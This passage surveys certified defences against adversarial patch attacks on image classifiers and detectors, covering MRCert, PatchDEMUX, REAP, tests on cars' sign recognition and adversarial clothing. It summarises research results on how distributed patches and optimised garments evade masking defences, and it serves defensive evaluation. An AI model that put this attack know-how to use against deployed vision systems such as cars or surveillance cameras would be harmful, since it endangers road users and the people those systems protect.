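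Zhou and colleagues designed the attack without using information about the detectors, so that all of them faced the same test. This is reasonable for a comparison, but an attacker who knows which detector is running could tailor the attack to it. At τ = 0.8, HiCert's certificate covers 93.8% of ImageNet images against 32-pixel patches, so even a perfect attack could succeed on no more than about 6% of the images.

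### Certifying an image that may already carry a patch

A certificate normally covers a clean test image and every patched version an attacker could make from it. A deployed system, however, receives images that may already be patched. *MRCert* credits Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) with a way to certify such inputs. Their paper, *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, extends patch certificates to models that label every pixel of an image.

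If an attacker puts a patch on a clean image, restoring the original pixels is also a one-patch change. If the system can prove that no single patch on the incoming image would change its answer, the proof covers this restoration too. The system must therefore give the clean image the same answer.

Such a certificate assumes that the input carries at most one patch of the permitted size. It guarantees that the patch did not cause the answer, but not that the answer is correct. If the system mislabels the clean image, a patched version can receive the same wrong label with a valid certificate, as Zhou and colleagues point out. This is more likely for a defence with low accuracy on clean images.

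#### Why two masks are not enough

PatchCleanser's certificate for a test image requires the classifier to predict the correct label under every pair of masks. The correct label for an incoming image is unknown, so the natural substitute is to require the classifier to predict the same label under every pair of masks as it does for the unmasked image.

If a clean image was certified, a patched version that fools the base model can't pass this test. Suppose the clean image shows a dog and the model labels the patched version "toaster". One of the masks covers the patch, and under that mask the model predicts "dog", as it did for the clean image. The two labels differ, so the system issues no certificate. PatchCleanser's second round will still recover "dog", but the user cannot know that this answer has a guarantee.

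Designing PatchCleanser for two patches does not solve the problem. It would then use two masks to detect an attack and two more to recover from it, which strengthens the guarantee for clean images. But an image would still be certified only if every masked copy received the same label as the whole image, so an image that has fooled the base model would fail.

#### How the extra masks help

MRCert tries to work out whether the input already has a patch and applies a different test in each case. It chooses a label as follows:

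1. If every pair of masks gives the same label as the whole image, return that label.
2. Otherwise, look for one mask whose label stays the same whichever two masks the defence adds, and return that label.
3. Otherwise, look for two masks whose joint label stays the same whichever two masks the defence adds, and return that label.
4. If all of this fails, return the base model's label for the whole image.

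If MRCert returns a label at step 1, it issues a certificate only if every set of three masks gives that label. At step 2, it issues one only if there is a mask whose label stays the same when any three further masks are added. It issues no certificate at steps 3 and 4.

Three further masks are needed because the proof has to allow for a second patch on an input that already has one. Let A be the mask found at step 2, with the label "dog", and let B be a mask that covers the second patch. With A and B in place, the second patch is hidden, so the label is "dog" and stays "dog" under any two more masks. Steps 1, 2 and 3 each test enough added masks to include A and B together, so any label they return must be "dog". The procedure never reaches step 4, because A and B satisfy the test at step 3 if no earlier step has returned a label.

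Zhou and colleagues use the term round-trip certification for a guarantee, made in advance, that every one-patch version of a clean image will get both the correct label and a certificate. This guarantee requires the base model to label the clean image correctly under every set of four masks, which is demanding because four of PatchCleanser's 64-pixel masks could hide a third of the image. MRCert meets the condition for 38.7% of ImageNet images with 16-pixel patches and 15.6% with 32-pixel patches, compared with 30.5% and 12.1% for the voting defence VOT.

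#### Results on attacked images

Zhou and colleagues tested MRCert and PatchCURE on the attacked images described earlier, 500 from each dataset. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The attack used the gradients of the base model that the two defences share, without information about either recovery rule. The last column covers only images on which the patch fooled the base model.

| Images and patch width | Base model correct | PatchCURE correct | PatchCURE correct and certified | MRCert correct | MRCert correct and certified | MRCert, fooling patches only |
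|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 16 | 14.6% | 67.6% | 12.8% | 62.4% | 44.2% | 35.1% |
| ImageNet, 32 | 0% | 62.2% | 0% | 49.0% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| ImageNette, 16 | 54.6% | 98.4% | 42.0% | 97.4% | 93.8% | 88.1% |
| ImageNette, 32 | 0% | 98.0% | 0% | 95.2% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 16 | 67.2% | 94.4% | 61.0% | 93.0% | 77.4% | 41.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 32 | 0.8% | 91.0% | 0.2% | 82.4% | 46.8% | 46.6% |

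The 35.1% is a share of the 427 ImageNet images that fooled the base model, or about 150 images. PatchCURE's figure in that column would be 0% in every row. This follows without running an attack, because its certificate requires agreement with the base model's label, which is always wrong in this column. The zero does not mean that PatchCURE is less robust. It returned the correct label more often than MRCert in all six rows, by 13 points on ImageNet with 32-pixel patches, but for these images only MRCert can identify which of its answers have a guarantee.

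Because the attack did not account for the recovery rules, the accuracies of both defences are upper bounds and may be loose. An attacker who knows MRCert could try to cause a wrong label or remove the certificate. Round-trip certification covers both, so it limits the damage such an attacker could do. On ImageNet with 16-pixel patches, 44.2% of the attacked images were correctly classified and certified, and the round-trip figure is 38.7%, so a better attack could remove at most about 5.5 points, apart from sampling error. On CIFAR-10 with 32-pixel patches, the figures are 46.8% and 28.2%, a gap of 18.6 points.

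### Attacks outside the proof

Levine and Feizi attacked strip voting with changes to the whole image, under an L-infinity limit. This attack reaches all 32 strips instead of eight, so the certificate offers no protection. They considered that the defence might even be unusually vulnerable, because every strip is under attack at once. Its accuracy fell below that of the undefended network, but not dramatically, and part of the gap existed before the attack because strip voting has lower clean accuracy. The attack was fairly light, with a single run of 50 small steps per image, so a stronger one might produce a different result.

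A more serious case is an attacker who still changes only a small part of the image but spreads the changes over several separate regions. In *DorPatch* (2024), He, Ma and colleagues point out that a physical attacker can use several stickers instead of one compact patch. They found that spreading the changes out is not enough by itself, because PatchCleanser's masks disrupted an older distributed attack enough for the defence to recover many of the correct labels. Their own attack uses changes that still work when a mask hides some of them. It evaded PatchCleanser on most images without using any knowledge of the defence, and PatchCleanser certified many of the wrong answers.

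This does not contradict PatchCleanser's theorem. The proof assumes that some mask covers everything the attacker changed, and no mask does when the changes are spread over the whole image. The theorem also requires the clean image to pass the two-mask test, whereas here the system runs that test on an image the attacker has already altered.

The certificate on the altered image is true in the narrow sense that no additional single patch would change the prediction. If the model predicts "toaster" under every pair of masks, then "toaster" is stable. But this does not show that the clean image would get the same prediction, because no single patch can turn the altered image back into the original.

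Masking can defend against several patches, but the number of predictions grows quickly. With 36 masks, certifying against one patch takes 666 predictions. He et al. put the number at about 198,000 for two patches and 25.5 million for three. Many of those predictions repeat the same combination of masks, and counting each combination once reduces the totals to about 67,000 and 2.4 million. Even so, an attacker can add another small sticker far more easily than the defender can allow for one, and each additional mask hides more of the object that the model has to recognise. Any certificate shown to users should therefore include the assumed number and size of patches.

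## Whether the worst placement is a realistic one

A certificate that holds at every placement assumes that the attacker can put a patch anywhere. This is the natural assumption in security work, because attackers will look for the weakest spot. An average over placements doesn't show how effective a patch is at that spot. In PatchMap, one patch fooled 39% of images at a random placement and 84% at the best placement for the attacker.

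The same assumption can look odd to someone installing a camera. An attacker cannot attach a patch to the sky, and a printed patch has to keep working while the camera moves, so its maker cannot fit the pixels to a single frame. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) lists unrealistic assumptions in earlier tests, including that patches can sit "anywhere on the image", are always square and upright, and never change with the light.

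A guarantee that covers impossible placements is still valid, since it also covers the possible ones. But if an image fails certification because of an impossible placement, such as a patch in the sky, the reported accuracy may be lower than a real attacker could make it.

### One patch cannot be in two places

*PatchDEMUX* addresses a case where the simplest worst-case calculation overstates what the attacker can do. The defence protects multi-label classifiers, which list everything in a picture ("dog, bicycle, people") instead of choosing one label. It treats each possible label as a separate yes-or-no question and runs PatchCleanser on each.

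The simple certificate also takes the labels one at a time. If an object is in the picture and its label passes the two-mask test, it counts as a sure hit. If the label fails the test, it counts as a possible miss. A label for an absent object that fails the test counts as a possible false label. Then

certified recall = sure hits / (sure hits + possible misses)

certified precision = sure hits / (sure hits + possible false labels)

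where recall is the share of the objects present that the system finds, and precision is the share of its labels that are right. Both figures are valid lower bounds, but they can be too low, because the labels may fail at different placements and one patch has only one. Location-aware certification corrects for this:

1. Run the simple certificate and collect the labels of present objects that fail.
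2. For each of these labels, mark every mask that belongs to a failing pair. A patch that lies under an unmarked mask cannot make the system miss that object.
3. For each mask, count the labels for which it is marked.
4. Take the highest count. One patch can cause at most that many misses, so the other failed labels become sure hits.

Suppose a picture contains a dog, a bicycle and some people, and four masks, one for each corner, together cover every patch placement. The labels for the dog and the bicycle fail when masks hide both lower corners, and the label for the people fails when masks hide both upper corners.

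| Label | Upper left | Upper right | Lower left | Lower right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | safe | safe | at risk | at risk |
| Bicycle | safe | safe | at risk | at risk |
| People | at risk | at risk | safe | safe |
| Number at risk | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The simple certificate counts three possible misses, which gives a certified recall of 0 out of 3. But the highest count for any one mask is two, so at least one label survives and certified recall rises to 1 out of 3. The certificate does not specify which label survives, because that depends on where the patch is. The system still finds the people if the patch is in the lower half, and the dog and the bicycle if it is in the upper half.

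The same procedure limits the number of false labels. The next table gives results for patches covering 2% of the image, tested on about 41,000 photographs from MS-COCO, which has 80 possible labels. Average precision summarises precision over a range of recall levels, here from 25% upwards.

| What the calculation allows the attacker | Certified average precision |
|---|---|
| A separate placement for every label | 41.8% |
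| One placement for all misses and another for all false labels | 44.9% |
| One placement, chosen to cause misses | 46.0% |
| One placement, chosen to add false labels | 49.5% |

The largest gain is about 8 points, but it holds only if the attacker just wants to add false labels. The gain is about 3 points whatever the attacker's aim. That figure is still slightly pessimistic because it allows two placements. An attacker limited to one could always choose the placement that causes the most misses, so a bound for that attacker should lie between 44.9% and 46.0%, a further gain of at most 1.1 points.

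The location-aware bound is also somewhat loose within each mask. At the image size in this experiment, one of the 36 masks covers roughly 3,000 placements, and two labels at risk under the same mask may be at risk at different placements. Even so, placement is probably not the main reason the certified figures are low. On clean images the defended system reaches 85.3%, about 40 points above the location-aware bound. *PatchDEMUX* attributes the gap mainly to masks that hide small objects completely.

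### Patches the certificate did not allow for

Location-aware certification depends on the attacker using a single patch. In the example, an attacker with one patch at the top and another at the bottom puts all three labels at risk, and certified recall returns to zero.

For ordinary classifiers, it is known how much a second patch reduces certified accuracy. Zhou and colleagues point out that PatchCURE could withstand two patches only under the same four-mask condition as MRCert's round-trip certificate. Their round-trip figures therefore also apply to two patches, and can be compared with PatchCURE's one-patch results on the same base model.

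| Images | Patch width | Certified, one patch | Certified, two patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 16 pixels | 63.5% | 38.7% |
| ImageNet | 32 pixels | 53.4% | 15.6% |
| ImageNette | 16 pixels | 97.2% | 87.4% |
| ImageNette | 32 pixels | 93.7% | 66.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 pixels | 90.0% | 63.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 pixels | 80.9% | 28.2% |

With two 48-by-48-pixel patches, PatchCURE and the voting defence VOT certified no images. Defences can certify more images when the patches are smaller and the images are easier. On ImageNette, Xiang and colleagues certified 89.2% of 500 images with PatchCleanser against two squares that each covered 1% of the image.

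Two patches weaken detection less than recovery, because detection needs only two masks to cover them, rather than four. Zhou and colleagues tested HiCert on 5,000 ImageNet images with patches covering 1% of the image in total. Certified accuracy was 82.0% for one square, 81.1% for a rectangle of any shape and 80.2% for two squares. False alarms increased more. HiCert raised a warning on 47.1% of the correctly labelled clean images when it allowed for one square, 55.6% for any rectangle and 61.2% for two squares.

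A patch's shape on its own seems to matter little if the defender can estimate it beforehand. In the PatchGuard experiments, Xiang and colleagues found that certified accuracy depended mostly on how many pixels the patch covered, and was about the same for rectangles as for squares. Treating two distant patches as one large patch does not help much, because the region that contains both can be too big to certify.

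A patch can also cover more pixels than the certificate assumes. If a system crops each road sign tightly and enlarges the crop to 224 pixels wide, a certificate for 32-pixel patches covers a sticker about 5 inches wide on a 36-inch stop sign (36 × 32/224 ≈ 5.1). The smallest patch that Hingun and colleagues tested was 10 inches wide, or about 62 pixels in such a crop.

If the system classifies the whole frame instead, the sticker appears larger in the image as the car approaches. A sticker that is 32 pixels wide at 20 metres is almost 34 pixels wide at 19 metres, which puts it outside the threat set. Rotation has a similar effect, because a 32-pixel square turned by 10 degrees only fits inside an upright square 37 pixels wide.

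A larger patch can defeat a defence even if the defence assumes nothing about patch size. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested feature norm clipping, which limits the strength of a network's internal features, on a detector that locates people in photographs. With patches of the usual size, the defended detector kept an average precision above 53%, compared with 37.3% for the undefended one. The researchers then made the patches 1.5 times as wide and optimised them against the defence, and the defended detector lost its advantage.

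### Tests with road signs, cars and clothes

REAP was an early attempt to measure patch attacks on a large scale under realistic conditions. Hingun and colleagues took 14,651 road signs from street photographs and worked out how a flat sticker on each sign would look from the camera's angle and in the scene's light. They could then add any patch by computer. To check the method, they photographed 44 pairs of real signs with and without a printed patch and compared the photographs with the computed versions.

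The attacker in these tests knows the detector but makes only one patch for each type of sign, using five example images. The table gives the share of signs that three undefended detectors missed or misclassified.

| Detector | No patch | One patch, 10 × 10 inches | Two patches, 10 × 20 inches each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 4.3% | 15.4% | 50.0% |
| YOLOF | 18.5% | 33.7% | 72.8% |
| DINO | 14.1% | 32.0% | 62.8% |

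The small patch added 11 to 18 points, and Hingun and colleagues concluded that patches are less dangerous than researchers had believed. They also ran the common test, which uses drawings of signs pasted into photographs. On Faster R-CNN, the small patch succeeded on 73.1% of the drawn signs but only 39.2% of the real ones. Much of the difference came from lighting. Without the adjustment for light, the success rate on real signs rose by 14 points for Faster R-CNN and 23 for YOLOF.

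The reassuring result may be partly due to a limited attack. The 39.2% comes from a simpler version of the benchmark, with 11 groups of signs and 50 example images per patch instead of five. In that version, the small patch raised the share of missed signs by 23 to 32 points according to the results table, but by 8 to 12 points according to the text.

Making a separate patch for each sign also raised the attacker's success rate, from 5.1% to 16.0% against a Faster R-CNN trained on patched images. The researchers call the result for separate patches an upper bound on what any attack could do, but it comes from a gradient attack, and a longer search or a better position on the sign might succeed more often.

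#### Cars that remember signs

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested commercial sign-recognition systems in four popular car models. They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, computed the patches on two publicly available detectors, and stuck them on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They drove towards each sign at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, three times for each of 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car. Every attempt succeeded in two combinations and failed in the other 28, giving an overall success rate of 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for transfer to other detectors.

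The researchers suggest that memory is one reason. In three of the four cars, a sign shown for one second stayed in the system's memory for at least a minute after they hid it, until the car passed the spot. A patch meant to hide a sign from such a car therefore has to work every time the system could detect the sign, while a patch meant to make the car detect a sign that isn't there has to work only once.

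Suppose a car has n independent chances to read a sign, and a patch works each time with probability p. A hiding attack then succeeds with probability pⁿ, and an attack that creates a false sign succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 20 chances, a hiding patch that works 90% of the time succeeds only 12% of the time overall, while a false sign that works 10% of the time succeeds 88% of the time. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real difference is smaller. But Wang and colleagues found that the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from 50% to 90% by the usual measure to 6.6% or less when the researchers accounted for memory, even when the attacker knew the detector.

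But memory is unlikely to explain why most attacks failed on the road. Both successful combinations involved stop signs and the same car, and that car had a memory for stop signs. The one car without such a memory withstood every attack. A simpler explanation is that most of the patches worked on the public detectors but not on the commercial ones. If so, the 6.7% is a poor guide to what an attacker with a copy of the car's software could do.

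Because the car keeps detected signs in memory, the number of frames that need a certificate depends on the attack. One certified frame is enough against a hiding attack, provided that the patch is within the assumed size in that frame, but every frame needs a certificate against a false sign. A frame-by-frame calculation also repeats the mistake in the simple multi-label bound by assuming that the attacker can choose a new placement and new content for every frame. In reality, a sticker keeps the same pattern, and its position in the image depends on how the car moves.

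#### Clothes that leave no choice of placement

Zhang and colleagues made placement almost irrelevant by covering most of the body. They optimised a pattern for a shirt and trousers on a computer model of a person, viewed from many angles. They also shifted the pattern at random during optimisation, because a pattern made without such shifts lost much of its effect when the cloth sat slightly differently. They optimised the final design against three detectors at once, one undefended and two defended, then printed it on fabric and filmed two people turning in a circle in the clothes.

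The undefended detector missed the person in 96.1% of frames. With each of nine defences, none of them certified, it missed the person in 64.8% to 98.4% of frames. Clothes optimised against the undefended detector alone fooled an adversarially trained one in only 5.5% of frames, so preparing for defences helped the attacker a great deal. In the computer tests, a random pattern left average precision at 73% or more for eight of the nine defended detectors and at 48% for SAC, which suggests that the optimised pattern caused most of the drop in precision.

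Certificates for small patches do not cover an attack like this. Research has continued in this direction. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes patches that blend in with clothing while lowering the detector's confidence, distorting the box it draws around a person and disrupting the step that removes duplicate boxes. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) proposes a defence against both separate patches and patterns that cover whole garments.

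### Limiting the placements to feasible ones

A tester can define a set of feasible placements, such as all positions on the surface of a sign, and look for the worst one in that set. This is less strict than allowing the patch anywhere, but covers more than the positions that happened to be tested. With strip voting, the tester recounts the votes only at the feasible positions. With PatchCleanser, the image passes if every feasible placement lies under at least one mask that belongs to no failing pair. In the three-label example, if an attacker could reach only the upper half of the scene, for instance with a hanging banner, only the label for people would be at risk, and certified recall would rise from 1 out of 3 to 2 out of 3.

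Knowing which placements are feasible can also improve the defence. Suppose a sign always fills the central 112 by 112 pixels of a 224-pixel image, and a 32-pixel patch has to fit on it. The patch then has 112 − 32 + 1 = 81 starting positions along each axis, instead of the 193 it would have on the whole image. With six masks per axis, each has to cover 14 positions, so masks 32 + 14 − 1 = 45 pixels wide are enough. One such mask hides about 16% of the sign, while the usual 64-pixel mask can hide 33%. An attack that tries every placement also has to test only 6,561 of them instead of 37,249.

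The set of allowed placements may leave out some that an attacker can use. A set limited to the object would exclude Karmon and colleagues' corner patches, and a poster or a passer-by's jacket can put a pattern in many places that a tester might rule out. A running system also has to determine the set itself. If it uses a second network to outline the sign and allows for patches only inside the outline, a patch that distorts the outline can escape the masks. This problem does not arise in a test on labelled images, because the tester can use outlines drawn by hand on the clean images.

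### Which figure serves which decision

A tester can report the worst result over all placements, the worst over feasible placements, or the average over a stated distribution of placements. If the distribution contains only feasible placements, then for the same system, images and permitted patch contents

accuracy at the worst placement ≤ accuracy at the worst feasible placement ≤ average accuracy.

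In an invented example, a system correctly labels 90 of 100 clean images of signs. An attacker who can place a patch anywhere in the image can make the system mislabel 40 of those 90, which reduces accuracy to 50%. If the patch must stay on the sign, the attacker can make it mislabel 25, and accuracy is 65%. A patch at a random position on the sign causes eight of the 90 to be mislabelled on average, for an accuracy of 82%.

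| Figure | What the tester has to state | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Worst over all placements | Size, shape and number of patches | Choosing a defence before knowing where it will run, and checking a proof |
| Worst over feasible placements | The same, plus the feasible set and the reasons for it | Deciding whether to approve a particular installation |
| Average over a distribution | The distribution, and how the patch content is chosen | Estimating how often errors will occur, and the expected losses |

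The average is the easiest of the three figures to measure. For a fixed printed pattern, 1,000 independent trials give the success rate to within about three percentage points. A tester can usually obtain only bounds on the other two figures.

An average is useful when nobody chooses the placement with a particular camera in mind. Hingun and colleagues imagine such a case, in which an attacker hands out identical stickers for use on millions of signs. If the stickers add errors on 11% of the signs, a road authority can expect about 110 more misread signs per thousand stickered. The average is of little use for a single junction where an attacker has time to try different positions, because the authority then needs to know the worst feasible placement.

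The distribution of views can change the result as much as the attack does. Zhang and colleagues' clothes defeated the adversarially trained detector in 64.8% of frames on average over a full turn of the body, but from the front they defeated every defence in more than 80% of frames. The front-view figure is the relevant one for a camera above a gate that people walk towards. The full-turn average is better suited to a car that encounters pedestrians from all sides, although it should also weight distances by how often they occur. If the car also uses information from earlier frames, the tester should count whole encounters instead of frames.
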